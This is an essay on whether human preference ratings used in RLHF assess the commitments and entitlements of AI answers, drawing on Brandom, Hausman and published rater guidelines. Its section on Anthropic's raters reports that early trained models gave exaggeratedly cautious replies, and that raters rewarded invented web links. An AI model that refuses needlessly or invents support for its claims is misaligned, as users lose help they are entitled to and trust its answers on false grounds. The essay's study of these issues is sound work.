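# Do human ratings of AI answers judge commitment and entitlement, or only record preferences?

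## Commitment, entitlement and how answers are rated

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. A model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. In a later stage, the developer shows people pairs of the model's answers and asks which answer in each pair is better. The developer then uses a large number of these short verdicts to change how the model responds. This stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

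A rater's verdict on an AI answer can be read in two ways. It may express a preference, like a diner's choice of soup over salad. It may also be a judgment on the answer as a claim, such as that nobody had grounds for asserting it, that it conflicts with something two lines earlier, or that a reader who relied on it would be harmed. The kind of verdict a developer has collected affects whether the trained model has learned to produce answers that people like or answers that somebody could defend. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the American philosopher Robert Brandom developed a detailed vocabulary for judgments on claims that makes this question more precise.

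### What an assertion does

Brandom describes assertion, the act of putting something forward as true, by what it changes between people. Suppose one traveller tells another that the 9.40 to Leeds leaves from platform 4. She has undertaken a commitment to that claim and to what follows from it, including that the train does not leave from platform 6 and that anyone waiting there will miss it, even if she has not thought of either. She has also given her listener a licence to walk to platform 4 relying on what she said, and to tell someone else the same. If a guard then says that the Leeds train goes from platform 6 today, she has to give a reason for her claim (for example, that she has just read the departure board), name the person who told her, or withdraw it.

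Her entitlement depends on whether she can meet that demand. A speaker is entitled to a commitment when it is justified, or when others may take it as justified until someone challenges it. If every assertion needed a proven reason before it counted, each reason would need another, and nobody could begin making assertions. Brandom therefore lets listeners grant entitlement to many claims by default, until someone challenges them. In the simplest case, the challenger asserts something incompatible with the claim. That assertion is also a commitment, so others can challenge it in turn.

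Entitlement also passes from person to person. The listener who repeats the platform number inherits his entitlement from the traveller and can defer to her if anyone asks, but if she loses her entitlement, he loses his too. A speaker can also lose entitlement to a claim by committing to an incompatible one. Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one removes entitlement to the other.

On Brandom's account, following a conversation means keeping score, an idea he takes from the philosopher David Lewis, who compared conversation to a baseball game. Each participant tracks what every speaker, herself included, is committed to, and which of those commitments the speaker is entitled to. Brandom explains a sentence's meaning by how asserting it changes these scores. *Making "Reasons" Explicit* (Laurier, 2009) illustrates how commitment and entitlement carry over from one claim to another.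 Anyone committed to the sky's being red is also committed to its not being blue, so commitment carries over. That a match is dry supports the claim that it will light if struck, but only entitlement carries over, and a further fact, such as the match being extremely cold, can count against the conclusion even though the match is still dry.

### Being committed and being taken to be committed

The traveller's commitment is a status, while the guard's treating her as committed is an attitude, which can be mistaken. A listener may overlook what her claim implies or credit her with a reason she lacks, and two listeners may disagree about what she is committed or entitled to. Brandom holds that these statuses exist only because people adopt such attitudes towards one another. Even so, no single listener's attitude determines a speaker's status. A rating is an attitude in this sense, so a rater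 may mark an answer as unsupported when it is well supported.

Brandom argues that these attitudes cannot be reduced to regular behaviour, which a researcher could count, because regularity alone does not determine a norm. Suppose a rater has judged ten pairs of medical answers and each time chose the answer that the medical sources support, which was also the longer one. Her record fits both "choose the supported answer" and "choose the longer answer", along with any number of stranger patterns. In the eleventh pair, the supported answer is shorter. Whichever answer she picks, she continues one pattern and breaks another, so her record alone cannot show that she has made a mistake. Brandom took this point from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein and calls the problem gerrymandering, by analogy with redrawing electoral boundaries to suit a chosen result. Deciding which pattern she ought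 to follow requires a norm from outside the record. Agreement on the pattern would not help, because breaking a pattern is not necessarily a mistake. A man who drinks coffee at four every day breaks a habit if he drinks tea one day, but he does nothing incorrect.

Rewards and penalties do not by themselves settle what counts as correct. A sanction, broadly, is a response that treats a performance as correct or incorrect. Brandom imagines a community in which only people who carry a leaf from a certain tree may enter a certain hut. Its members might beat an intruder with sticks or bar him from the weekly festival. Beating only hurts him, while barring changes his standing, meaning what he may properly do next. But a disposition to beat or to bar is still behaviour, and any finite record of it fits many patterns. The people who impose the penalty may also pick the wrong person. Brandom concludes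 that assessing is itself something people do correctly or incorrectly. He thinks written rules don't remove the difficulty either, because people can also apply a rule incorrectly. A developer who has a million past choices, or a detailed manual for raters, has therefore not yet shown what the choices were judgments of.

### Laurier's objection

Brandom introduces commitment and entitlement as counterparts of obligation and permission, but Laurier argues that the comparison cannot be right. Anyone who has an obligation to do something also has permission to do it, whereas a person can be committed to something without being entitled to it. Brandom's own use of the words requires this, since people constantly commit themselves to things they have no right to. In Laurier's example, a person is committed to killing a neighbour because he said he would, but the commitment gives him no reason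 of the kind that would entitle him to do it. Permission also differs from entitlement, because a person may have permission to do something without having any reason to do it, while entitlement seems to need a reason or a justification.

Laurier also argues against a definition that Brandom suggests, on which being committed to a course of action means not being entitled to its opposite, just as being obliged to act means not being permitted to refrain. A speaker may be committed both to doing something and to not doing it. By the definition, each commitment removes her entitlement to the opposite course, so she is entitled to neither. But Brandom accepts that she may still be entitled to one of them. Laurier concludes that the definition must be rejected. He restricts the notion of incompatibility in a similar way, so that a claim removes a speaker's entitlement to an incompatible claim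 only if she is entitled to the first.

Laurier has a wider doubt, though he presents his aim as clarification. It seems to him that one commitment simply necessitates another, with no "ought" involved. The "ought" applies when someone acknowledges a commitment, because it would be irrational to openly accept that the sky is red but refuse to accept that it is not blue. He would rebuild the account on entitlements and acknowledgements.

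The narrower objection is more useful for studying ratings. A chatbot's confident falsehood is a commitment without entitlement, which would be impossible to describe if commitment were a kind of obligation with permission built in. Ratings therefore need to score commitment and entitlement separately. The wider doubt affects ratings less, because a rater can check what else a person who accepts an answer must accept to be consistent, regardless of where exactly the norm resides.

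### Two answers to a question about lisinopril

In the rating task, a rater (a person paid or recruited to judge model answers) reads a prompt, which is the user's message, and two answers to it. She usually has guidelines, which are written criteria for judging that may run from a single sentence to many pages. She picks the better answer and sometimes records how much better it is. In the simplest version of the task, she never records a reason. The developer collects many of these preference ratings and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which learns to score any answer, giving higher scores to the kinds of answers raters chose. Further training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

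In a hypothetical case, a user who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks whether it is all right to take ibuprofen. Answer A is that the two medicines do not interact. Answer B is that an occasional dose is usually tolerated, but regular use can weaken the effect of lisinopril and strain the kidneys.

Official sources contradict A. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, which lowers blood pressure by relaxing and widening the blood vessels. The *Lisinopril* page from Britain's National Health Service (last reviewed in February 2026) lists painkillers such as ibuprofen among the medicines that may not mix well with it. The American label in RemedyRepack's *Lisinopril tablets, for oral use* (2026) carries a warning that non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), which include ibuprofen, may reduce lisinopril's effect on blood pressure. In patients who are elderly, are short of fluid or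 already have weak kidneys, the combination may also damage kidney function, usually reversibly, and the label includes an instruction for doctors to monitor it.

B is better supported, though less so than it first appears. The label supports its claim about weakening the drug. The label supports its claim about kidneys mainly for the vulnerable patients just listed, whom B does not mention. Neither the NHS page nor the label's section on NSAIDs supports B's opening claim, that an occasional dose is usually tolerated, because neither separates occasional from regular use.

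Two trials described in *Cardiorenal Safety of OTC Analgesics*, an article on painkillers sold without prescription, come close to testing the claim, but the participants were taking ibuprofen with drugs other than ACE inhibitors. In one, 25 people aged 60 or over with mildly impaired kidneys, who were on a diuretic, took 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day for a week, with no significant change in blood pressure or kidney measures. In the other, 162 participants were on verapamil, and three weeks of the same ibuprofen dose made no significant difference to blood pressure compared with placebo. *Comparative effects of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) on blood pressure*, however, compared patients and found that systolic pressure (the higher figure in a reading) rose by 2 mmHg in people on NSAIDs relative to people on acetaminophen (paracetamol), and by 3 mmHg among those who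 also took an ACE inhibitor or a calcium-channel blocker. Doctors did not seem to notice so small a rise, though according to the article it is enough to increase risk.

A full scorekeeping judgment of A would therefore go roughly like this. Whoever stands behind A is committed to there being no interaction, and so to several claims that A leaves unstated: that ibuprofen will not disturb the control of the user's blood pressure, that a seventy-five-year-old with poor kidneys needs no extra tests because of the combination, and that the user need not mention it to a doctor. A reader with no other information might grant entitlement to the claim by default. But the label is evidence against the claim, and A contains nothing that answers it, so whoever stands behind A is still committed to the claim but no longer entitled to it. The user therefore loses the licence to act on the answer, as does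 the sister to whom the user passes it on.

B needs a separate entry for each of its claims. The speaker is entitled to the claim that regular use can weaken the drug. The speaker is also entitled to the claim about kidneys, because it is worded as something that can happen, but a careful scorekeeper would note that a user could take the risk to be the same for everyone. Entitlement to "usually tolerated" is weak and rests largely on the fact that nobody has challenged it. Laurier distinguishes a reason that counts in favour of a claim from a reason that settles it, all things considered. B gives the user some reason to think that one tablet tonight will do no harm. If the user then mentions being seventy-five and on a diuretic, that is a reason against it, just as the cold was with the match, and the matter is no longer settled even though everything in B may still be true.

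So B is better than A, but the judgment involves much more than that ranking. A rater who chooses B may have made the full judgment, or she may equally have liked B's tone or length.

### Four tests

A rater's click looks the same whether she is judging commitment and entitlement or recording a preference, so the difference has to show in what she was asked to do, how her verdict responds when something changes, and what happens to the verdict afterwards. Brandom's account suggests four signs to look for. They are evidence but not proof, because two of them depend on patterns in a rater's choices, and patterns alone can't determine what the norm is.

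The test of standard is whether a verdict can be wrong by something other than the rater's own liking, and it comes from the gap between status and attitude. If a developer asks the rater which answer she would rather receive, and she would rather receive A, then her choice of A is correct as a report of her preference, whatever the label contains. She could misreport her preference, for instance by a slip of the mouse, but she could get nothing else wrong. If the developer asks which answer is medically accurate, her choice of A is a mistake, even if every other rater agrees with her. This test is the easiest to pass and the least informative. An instruction to choose the shorter answer supplies a standard that has nothing to do with liking, and a rater can violate it, but counting words doesn't require her to judge what an answer commits anyone to.

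Entitlement depends on support, so the test of grounds is whether a rater's verdict changes when the support changes and the wording does not. One could show a rater the two answers alone, then show her the same answers with the label beside them. If she first chose A because it was brief and reassuring, and now chooses B, she has responded to the evidence. One could also reverse the test by adding to A an impressive reference to a study that does not exist. This changes the wording but not the support, so a rater who now switches to A has responded to the appearance of support, and a model trained on many such verdicts could learn to produce that appearance. A rater who ignores the label may be indifferent to grounds or may not understand the label, and a researcher cannot tell which from her choice alone.

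A claim commits a speaker to what follows from it, so the test of consequences checks whether the verdict changes when an answer contradicts itself or implies something false. Suppose A later advised limiting ibuprofen because it can blunt the effect of lisinopril. Someone keeping score would notice that the answer now asserts and denies the same thing. Brandom's formula as it stands would leave the answer entitled to neither claim. Laurier's correction gives the more sensible result that the answer keeps its entitlement to the advice to limit ibuprofen, which the label supports, and loses its entitlement to the denial. Either way, the longer answer contains a fault that should affect the verdict, and a rater who prefers it for being more thorough has not kept score. False implications are harder to catch than contradictions because the answer may not state them. To see what is wrong with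 A's single sentence when the user has weak kidneys, the rater has to draw the inference herself and know enough medicine to reject the result.

The last test is answerability, which is whether the verdict treats someone as having to answer for the claim. The guard who contradicts the traveller expects her to give a reason or a retraction, and trusts her next announcement less if she gives neither. A verdict of "B is better" doesn't require anyone to defend A or withdraw it, and the user who has already read A isn't told about the verdict. It does lead to a penalty of a sort, since the reward model will learn to score answers like A lower and training will make them rarer. In the example of the hut and the leaf, this is closer to being beaten with sticks than to losing the right to attend the festival. A rating scheme could come nearer to passing if raters had to mark the offending sentence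 and state what is wrong with it, and someone then had to reply. Even then, the scheme would have to settle who must reply. The traveller is a person who can be asked, but it is far from obvious who takes her place when the speaker is a language model.

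## Whose commitments a rating could be about

Suppose a rater reads the two answers about lisinopril and ibuprofen and clicks B. She has expressed her own view, which she might contradict in the next pair, so the click may commit her to something. It may also be a judgment that whoever is responsible for answer A has claimed more than the evidence supports. Brandom's vocabulary applies in both cases, but to different people. The rater's side is easier to start with, although the word "preference" covers several things she might be doing.

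### Liking, choosing and judging better

Daniel Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four senses of "preference". An enjoyment comparison reports what someone likes more, as when he says that his mother prefers yellow roses to red ones. A choice ranking reports only what someone picks. A waiter who asks whether a diner would prefer the soup or the salad needs to know which to bring, not why she chose it. A comparative evaluation is a judgment that one thing is better than another, in some respect (a partial evaluation) or taking everything relevant into account (a total one). The fourth sense is favouring, as when a hiring policy gives one group a better chance. The people who carry out the policy need not like members of that group more or think them better.

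A click on B could have any of four explanations. The rater may have enjoyed B's tone, simply picked it, or judged it the better answer. She may also have followed an instruction to favour answers that mention a risk, without having any opinion of B.

A developer who asks which answer is better overall seems to want a total evaluation. Such an evaluation can take account of whether a claim has support, but also of length, clarity and tone, which may favour the other answer. Hausman gives the example of Margaret Thatcher, who might object to state health care on ideological grounds yet favour strengthening the National Health Service for political reasons. She would have to weigh these considerations before she could rank the policies overall. Similarly, a rater who thinks A is unsupported may still choose it because she gives more weight to brevity, and another may choose B for its length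 without considering whether it is true. A total evaluation can therefore include a judgment on entitlement that nobody can infer from the rater's choice.

Some economists define preference through choice to avoid asking what people have in mind, a position called revealed preference theory. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, objects that nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believed. Someone may prefer one thing but take another because she wrongly thinks the first is unavailable. In the medicines example, a rater may want the user to get the safer answer but click A because she wrongly believes that the two drugs do not interact, and so thinks B would worry a patient for nothing. A developer who took her click to show that she prefers reassurance to accuracy would misread her, because she wants accuracy but lacks a fact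 about lisinopril.

Erik Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, rejects Hausman's definition of preference and argues that economics does not need an explicit definition of that kind. A developer who only wants to predict which answers raters will pick could take a similar view, since the predictions may succeed whatever the picks express. The view is less useful to a developer who wants to treat the picks as evidence that an answer is well supported, because then it matters which raters judged the support and which liked the tone.

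### Preference as a commitment of the rater's own

Brandom (2011), in *What Do Expressions of Preference Express?*, starts from the gap between what people say they prefer and what they choose. A smoker insists that he prefers health to illness, believes that smoking causes illness, and goes on smoking. If preference is whatever a person's choices reveal, he prefers to smoke, and there is no irrationality to explain. Brandom proposes that saying "I prefer" expresses a commitment to choose in a certain way, whereas a habit of choosing shows only a disposition. Someone who says that she prefers Bach to Brahms commits herself to choosing Bach, other things being equal, when the choice comes up. If she always puts on Brahms, her disposition conflicts with her commitment, much as a person can fail to keep a promise. Unlike someone who has made a promise, though, she may change her mind.

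A rater who states a preference commits herself to a pattern of reasoning. Suppose that one action is necessary and sufficient for the outcome she prefers, that another is necessary and sufficient for the alternative, and that she cannot do both. Then, unless she has a competing commitment, she should do the first. The pattern doesn't specify the two actions, so it applies to more than one choice. A rater who says that she prefers cautious medical answers to reassuring ones is committed to clicking B, the cautious answer, and also to choosing the cautious answer when the next question is about aspirin. If cautious answers are always longer, she is also committed to choosing longer ones.

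Brandom (1998), in *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, also explains what it is to ascribe a preference to someone else. An onlooker may accept the inference from "Only an umbrella will keep her dry" to "She has a reason to open her umbrella." If he accepts the matching inferences about standing under an awning and staying in the car, he is treating her as someone who prefers to stay dry. The sentence "She prefers to stay dry" puts that pattern into words, much as an "if … then" sentence does for an inference from one claim to another. He can see how her reasons bear on her choice without thinking they are good reasons.

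On this account, even a rating that only records a preference has deontic content, because the rater has taken on a commitment that she may fail to honour. The contrast between judging commitments and recording preferences therefore needs restating as a question about whose commitments the rating concerns. Brandom adds that preferences are specific to the agent. A speaker who acknowledges one says nothing about what anyone else is committed to. The rater who prefers B has committed herself to certain choices, but she has not yet judged whether anyone was entitled to claim that the drugs do not interact.

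A rater's reasons can include a judgment about the answer. Besides the umbrella example, Brandom describes two other kinds of practical reasoning. If a bank requires neckties, every employee going to work has a reason to wear one, whatever he would like to wear. If repeating some gossip would harm someone to no purpose, anyone has a reason not to repeat it. Raters could choose B through any of these three kinds of reasoning. One likes cautious answers. Another works under guidelines that require her to reject unsupported medical claims, and she sees that A is unsupported. A third has no guidelines but thinks that A could harm a patient with weak kidneys and that nobody should give it. The second and third raters each use a judgment about A as a premise, and their click is the conclusion about what to do. In the simplest rating scheme, the developer receives only the click.

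A click expresses even less when a chatbot user sees two replies and carries on with one of them. The user has made a choice, but on Brandom's account a disposition to choose cannot serve as a premise in reasoning until the person can put it into words. A rater who clicks under the question "Which answer is better?" has at least answered a question, and "B is better" does not appear to be a remark about herself.

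### Whether the model can answer for its claims

A rater who judges A's claim to be unsupported seems to be judging whoever made it. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, describes how people learn a language through correction and guidance. To correct a learner in this sense is to treat them as having undertaken a commitment and as open to challenge, which is more than classifying their utterance as wrong. If the same holds for raters, a rater who judges A wrong treats its source as answerable. But Sambrotta agrees with the paper under discussion that current language models are not answerable for anything. On this view, their outputs simulate assertion, and training on human feedback falls short of the correction people receive because the models still learn statistical patterns rather than responsiveness to norms of inference.

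These two claims fit together awkwardly. If both are true, a rater who marks A as wrong is mistaken about the model, merely classifying text, or holding some person responsible for it. The point about statistical learning does not settle which, because it concerns what the model acquires from the correction, not whether the raters applied a norm of support when they made it.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for making assertions. The asserter's outputs must have the function of describing something, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only been through the first stage of training does not meet the first requirement. Fine-tuning for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, they argue, but the model still cannot be sanctioned. In a passage that Löhr quotes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility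 Gaps*, they explain that if sanctioning works through credibility, other speakers must keep track of an asserter's credibility, the asserter must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for it. People can mark down a model's outputs and feed the marks back, but the model has no interests, so nothing can be bad for it.

Ratings for accuracy may then help to give a model's outputs their descriptive function without being the sanctions that would make the model an asserter. However, a sanction may not have to be bad for its target. In Brandom's example of the hut, barring an intruder from the festival changes what he may properly do, whether or not he would have enjoyed going. A developer could likewise withdraw a model from medical questions after many answers like A, but it would be hard to show that the model had lost any standing. The withdrawal would more clearly change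 what the developer may offer and what users may rely on.

The missing interests matter less to whether a model can understand a claim. Sambrotta discusses recent proposals that sapience (Brandom's word for conceptual understanding) could exist without sentience (the conscious awareness of animals), citing Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience* (2026). On such a view, a system might grasp that "no interaction" rules out any need for extra kidney tests even though nothing matters to it. That would answer one argument against machine understanding, but it would not affect Butlin and Viebahn's objection. Sambrotta replies that sapience still requires some normative accountability, which current models lack.

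Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues on ethical grounds that language models cannot assert. Speakers who pass on knowledge in the ordinary way are disposed to take proper account of what the listener wants to find out, and to act on it. This disposition is a form of respect, and anyone who shows it in a joint enterprise is owed respect in return. People do not owe language models that kind of respect, so the models must lack the disposition, and without it they cannot assert. The argument depends heavily on the premise that people do not owe models this respect, which a defender of machine assertion could reject.

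Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, seek a middle position by considering how the ability to assert develops. They propose that chatbots make proto-assertions. On their view, a rater who corrects a chatbot might resemble a parent who holds a small child to what it says before the child can fully answer for it. Sambrotta objects that early learners are partially sensitive to norms of inference and that models are not sensitive to them at all. The corrections also differ, since a child hears the correction and can reply to it, while the rater's click goes only to the developer.

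### Developers, pretence and uptake

If the model cannot be held responsible for answer A, perhaps the developer must be. Löhr quotes several philosophers who take this view, including Green and Michel, who hold that such systems perform speech acts by proxy for the engineers who designed them. Answer A would then commit people at the developer to the claim that there is no interaction, and the rater would be assessing a claim made on behalf of the company that commissioned her rating.

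Löhr argues that the proxy account fails for sophisticated chatbots. He imagines a future assistant, Alexa 2.0, sold with a warning that it may need a year to adapt to its owner. If the owner orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes him an apology. But if it wrongly tells him that the sun is shining, or fails to turn on the oven at six, Löhr thinks a complaint to Amazon would be misdirected, because the company sold a device that makes mistakes while it learns and could not predict the particular mistake. Yet an assertion creates an obligation to the hearer, so somebody ought to owe the owner an apology or an excuse, and nobody suitable does. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. He would rather extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots than conclude that they do not speak.

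Löhr's argument is less persuasive for medical answers than for the weather. A developer that cannot foresee a particular sentence may still know that its system answers questions about medicines and sometimes gets them wrong. Löhr accepts that the seller becomes responsible if the errors persist after the learning period. Ratings work at this general level, since they affect the kinds of answers a system tends to give, but they do nothing for the particular user who would be owed an apology.

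The rating task also makes it hard to assign either answer to a speaker. Suppose the developer generated A and B from the same model, for the same question, to compare them. If the model had asserted both, or the developer had asserted both through it, one speaker would be committed to incompatible claims before any rater had seen them. It is more natural to treat the two answers as drafts, one of which the developer may later endorse. Similarly, an editor can tell a reporter that a sentence needs a source before the newspaper publishes it, when nobody has yet claimed anything to the reader.

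Another view that needs no real speaker, which Sambrotta credits to Fintan Mallory, is that users engage in make-believe, treating a chatbot's outputs as if an agent had asserted them. A rater who marks A as unsupported would then be judging a character in the pretence. Her verdict could still be wrong by a real standard, because the drug label and the patient's kidneys are real. Williams and Bayne find both make-believe and proxy assertion unsatisfactory. For the rater's purposes, make-believe explains well enough how she can assess A as a claim, but it provides nobody who could withdraw it.

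In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) places the whole normative side of the exchange between people and a model with the people. The people who receive an output enforce its correctness, only human participants are accountable, and the output's practical standing depends entirely on how people take it up. People assess the model's outputs when they keep score, but the model keeps no score. For Fenoglio, having commitments depends on position in a practice rather than ability, so no benchmark result could show that a model had acquired them. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

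This fits the idea of a rating as a judgment on a draft, but the dependence on uptake needs qualifying. A user who believes A and repeats it to her sister has taken it up, yet the label still counts against A. If uptake alone gave a claim its standing, Fenoglio would lose Brandom's distinction between being entitled to a claim and being treated as entitled to it. He seems to want to keep the distinction, since he describes hallucinations, the fluent falsehoods that models produce, as lacking epistemic entitlement. On his account a model can never hold that entitlement, so he must be assessing the claim apart from the model that produced it.

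### One answer scored claim by claim

Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, carries out an assessment of this kind in detail. In November 2025 Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet, a model made by the company Anthropic, for 150 to 200 words on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The answer favoured regulation over a ban, and Muhammad scored it as four commitments:

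- Adults should in general be free to choose their relationships and technologies.
- AI companions can bring genuine comfort to isolated or anxious people.
- They carry real risks, including dependency, social withdrawal and loss of privacy.
- Given all this, a ban would be disproportionate, and targeted regulation is the right response.

The score also includes the relations between these claims. Freedom and comfort support the conclusion, while the risks count against it unless regulation can manage them. If new evidence undermines the claim about comfort, the conclusion should lose some support.

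Muhammad then tested the score with two more prompts. One told Claude to reconsider in more critical terms, such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude made stronger claims in its new answer, including that companies may exploit loneliness for profit, but it defended the same conclusion by comparing AI companions to social media, which governments regulate but do not ban. Muhammad objects that if design for profit shapes people's choices, the appeal to free choice can no longer support the conclusion in the same way, and Claude had not revised that appeal. The other prompt stipulated that long-term studies had found more social withdrawal and worse mental health among users. Claude acknowledged the conflict and allowed that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread, but it never withdrew the claim about comfort. Muhammad concludes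 that Claude described how a rational speaker would revise her commitments without clearly revising its own.

The evidence is one exchange of three prompts, and some entries in the score are disputable. Whether exploitation calls for a ban depends on what else the scorekeeper believes. A speaker who hears of unnamed studies may reasonably give a conditional answer, and it is itself a commitment to say that a ban may be justified if the harms are serious and cannot be reduced. Muhammad complains that such hedging lets Claude describe how its position could be defeated without accepting the evidence that would defeat it. People hedge in the same way, as Muhammad admits, but others can remind them of what they said and later hold them to a revision. Readers supply most of the continuity between Claude's three answers.

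If a rater had simply clicked to choose Claude's first answer over one that recommended a ban, her click would have preserved almost none of this. It would not show which of the four commitments she noticed, whether she thought the claim about comfort had evidence behind it, or what she would expect to change if the claim proved false. A critic can challenge each entry in Muhammad's score, but only the overall result of a click. The fuller record takes more work, since Muhammad needed several pages to score three short answers.

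### Judging a claim while leaving the speaker open

Muhammad treated Claude as a single speaker in order to keep score, then concluded that Claude was not bound by the score. The entries still made sense. Almotahari discusses a simpler case, from Freiman and Miller, in which passengers hear an airport announcement that might come from an employee or a computer. If the gate number is wrong, a passenger can say so without deciding whether anybody asserted it. Besides marking a claim false, a rater can judge that anyone who asserted A would be committed to the claim that no extra kidney tests are needed, and would not be entitled to that commitment given the label. She can make this judgment about commitment and entitlement without deciding who, if anyone, has asserted A.

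She does have to make some assumptions about the imagined speaker, because entitlement depends on what a speaker has to go on. A pharmacist who has seen the user's kidney results may be entitled to tell him that an occasional ibuprofen tablet is fine. Someone who knows only that he takes lisinopril is in a weaker position. Entitlement also doesn't always depend on reasons the speaker can cite, since Brandom allows that a reliable observer may be entitled to a report without being aware of her own reliability. Two raters could therefore disagree about B's opening claim, that an occasional dose is usually tolerated, without either being mistaken about the medicine, because one imagines an experienced pharmacist and the other imagines someone who has only the published evidence.

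To find a contradiction in an answer, a rater must also treat the whole answer as coming from one speaker. Suppose again that A went on to advise limiting ibuprofen because it can blunt the effect of lisinopril. If two people had written the two sentences, they would simply disagree, and one of them might be fully entitled to what she wrote. The rater can assume a single speaker for the sake of the assessment, as Muhammad did across three prompts, without believing that such a speaker exists.

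Raters can make these judgments by imagining a speaker, but an imagined speaker cannot reply to a challenge or take anything back. If anyone owes a correction to a user who took ibuprofen every day because of A, it must be a particular person or company, and the rater does not learn which by judging the claim.

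## Anthropic's undefined criteria and OpenAI's written guidelines

Whether a rater assesses an answer as a claim or only picks the one she likes depends partly on what her employer asks her to do. In spring 2022, two AI companies published long accounts of what they had asked raters to do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), published a month later, describes a chat assistant trained at Anthropic. OpenAI wrote out its criteria and checked how well raters agreed with its own researchers, while Anthropic mostly let raters decide what the criteria meant. The appendices to the two papers make this contrast less sharp.

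### What Anthropic asked its raters

Anthropic's raters talked with a model and, after each message they typed, chose one of two replies to continue the conversation. In the helpfulness task, they could ask for help with anything the model could do in text, and they chose the "more helpful and honest" reply. In the other task, red teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues mostly let raters use their own sense of what was helpful or harmful, because the aim was to test the training method, not to define these words. The researchers hoped that many varied judgments would be worth as much as a smaller, carefully checked set.

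Raters clicked a button to show how strongly they preferred a reply. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a moderate preference for B and a strong objection to A would look the same in the data.

Most of the data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and the rest from the freelancing site Upwork. Of the roughly 20 people who had produced most of the early data, the researchers kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and did not select anyone for the quality of their verdicts. When they later compared labels on about 320 examples, researchers and raters agreed about 63% of the time, which the researchers describe as poor, since random choices would agree half the time. They also tried having raters review one another's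 conversations, but people who discussed difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores, so a low score did not necessarily mean careless work.

Anthropic seems to have collected mostly preferences, but it also told raters that lying isn't helpful and gave those doing the helpfulness task a page of worked examples. In one, a user asks what it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta, and the assistant quotes $317 for 8 October. Anthropic told raters never to reward such a reply, because the assistant "couldn't possibly have this information". This objection is about the assistant's entitlement to state the price, and it applies even if the price is correct.

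Another example separates a claim from its grounds more clearly. A user wants to introduce a new dog to the family cat. In one reply, the assistant says that its son Cody, an expert on animals, recommends introducing them slowly and watching for problems. In the other, it gives almost the same advice without mentioning a son. On its page, Anthropic calls the first reply dishonest and the second great. A rater who followed the examples would have had to prefer the second reply, even though both made the same recommendation, because the first relied on invented support.

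Anthropic gave raters a partial definition of honesty but left "helpful" and "harmful" largely for them to define. It is less certain whether raters applied the definition of honesty. Bai and colleagues did not expect much fact-checking, and report that raters often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work, although the page warned that the assistant would invent them. Mechanical Turk paid by the task, which encouraged quick conversations, and raters who tried each link would presumably have earned less per hour.

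The red-teaming question seems closer to a judgment of fault, since raters had to click on the worse reply. In a message to selected workers, the researchers suggested asking for vital information and treating inaccuracy, or at least confident inaccuracy, as harmful. A worker who followed this suggestion and asked about lisinopril should have clicked A, but she would not have been endorsing B. A third reply, "I can't answer that", might have been less harmful than either but no use to the patient. At an earlier stage of the project, many of the trained models gave exaggeratedly cautious replies, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to the red-teaming data, which identified replies to avoid without showing what a good reply to a difficult message would look like. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, summarises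 the verdicts as labels for the more helpful or harmless reply. This keeps the order within each pair but omits that the red-teaming raters were asked to pick the worse reply.

### What OpenAI asked, and how it changed its priorities

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI to rate outputs. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the raters had to work out what a stranger had wanted. For each prompt, they read four to nine outputs, scored each from 1 to 7 for overall quality, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Then they ranked the outputs from best to worst, with ties allowed. The researchers turned each ranking into pairs of outputs for training and dropped the ties.

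The instructions for the final evaluations asked raters to judge whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and defined each word. A helpful output follows the user's intention and helps with the task, a truthful one is accurate and does not mislead, and a harmless one does no physical, psychological or social harm. In one example under truthfulness, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The output should correct the premise, not reply that the reason isn't totally clear. Anyone who gave that reply would be accepting that she went to jail without saying so, and the rater had to notice this commitment.

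OpenAI screened candidates by having them flag sensitive text and rank outputs, with a flexible cutoff of 75% agreement with its researchers' labels on each task. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers marked, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Those who passed received training and could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group of contractors who had not taken the screening test agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%, so it is not obvious that screening produced the agreement. Neither figure can be compared directly with Anthropic's 63%, which measures agreement between raters and researchers on a different task. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons.

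OpenAI changed the priority of its criteria between training and evaluation. Raters producing training data were to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues postponed the difficult design decisions that training a model to refuse some requests would have required. For the final evaluations, they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Under the evaluation rules, raters could still prefer an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes fields such as medical advice.

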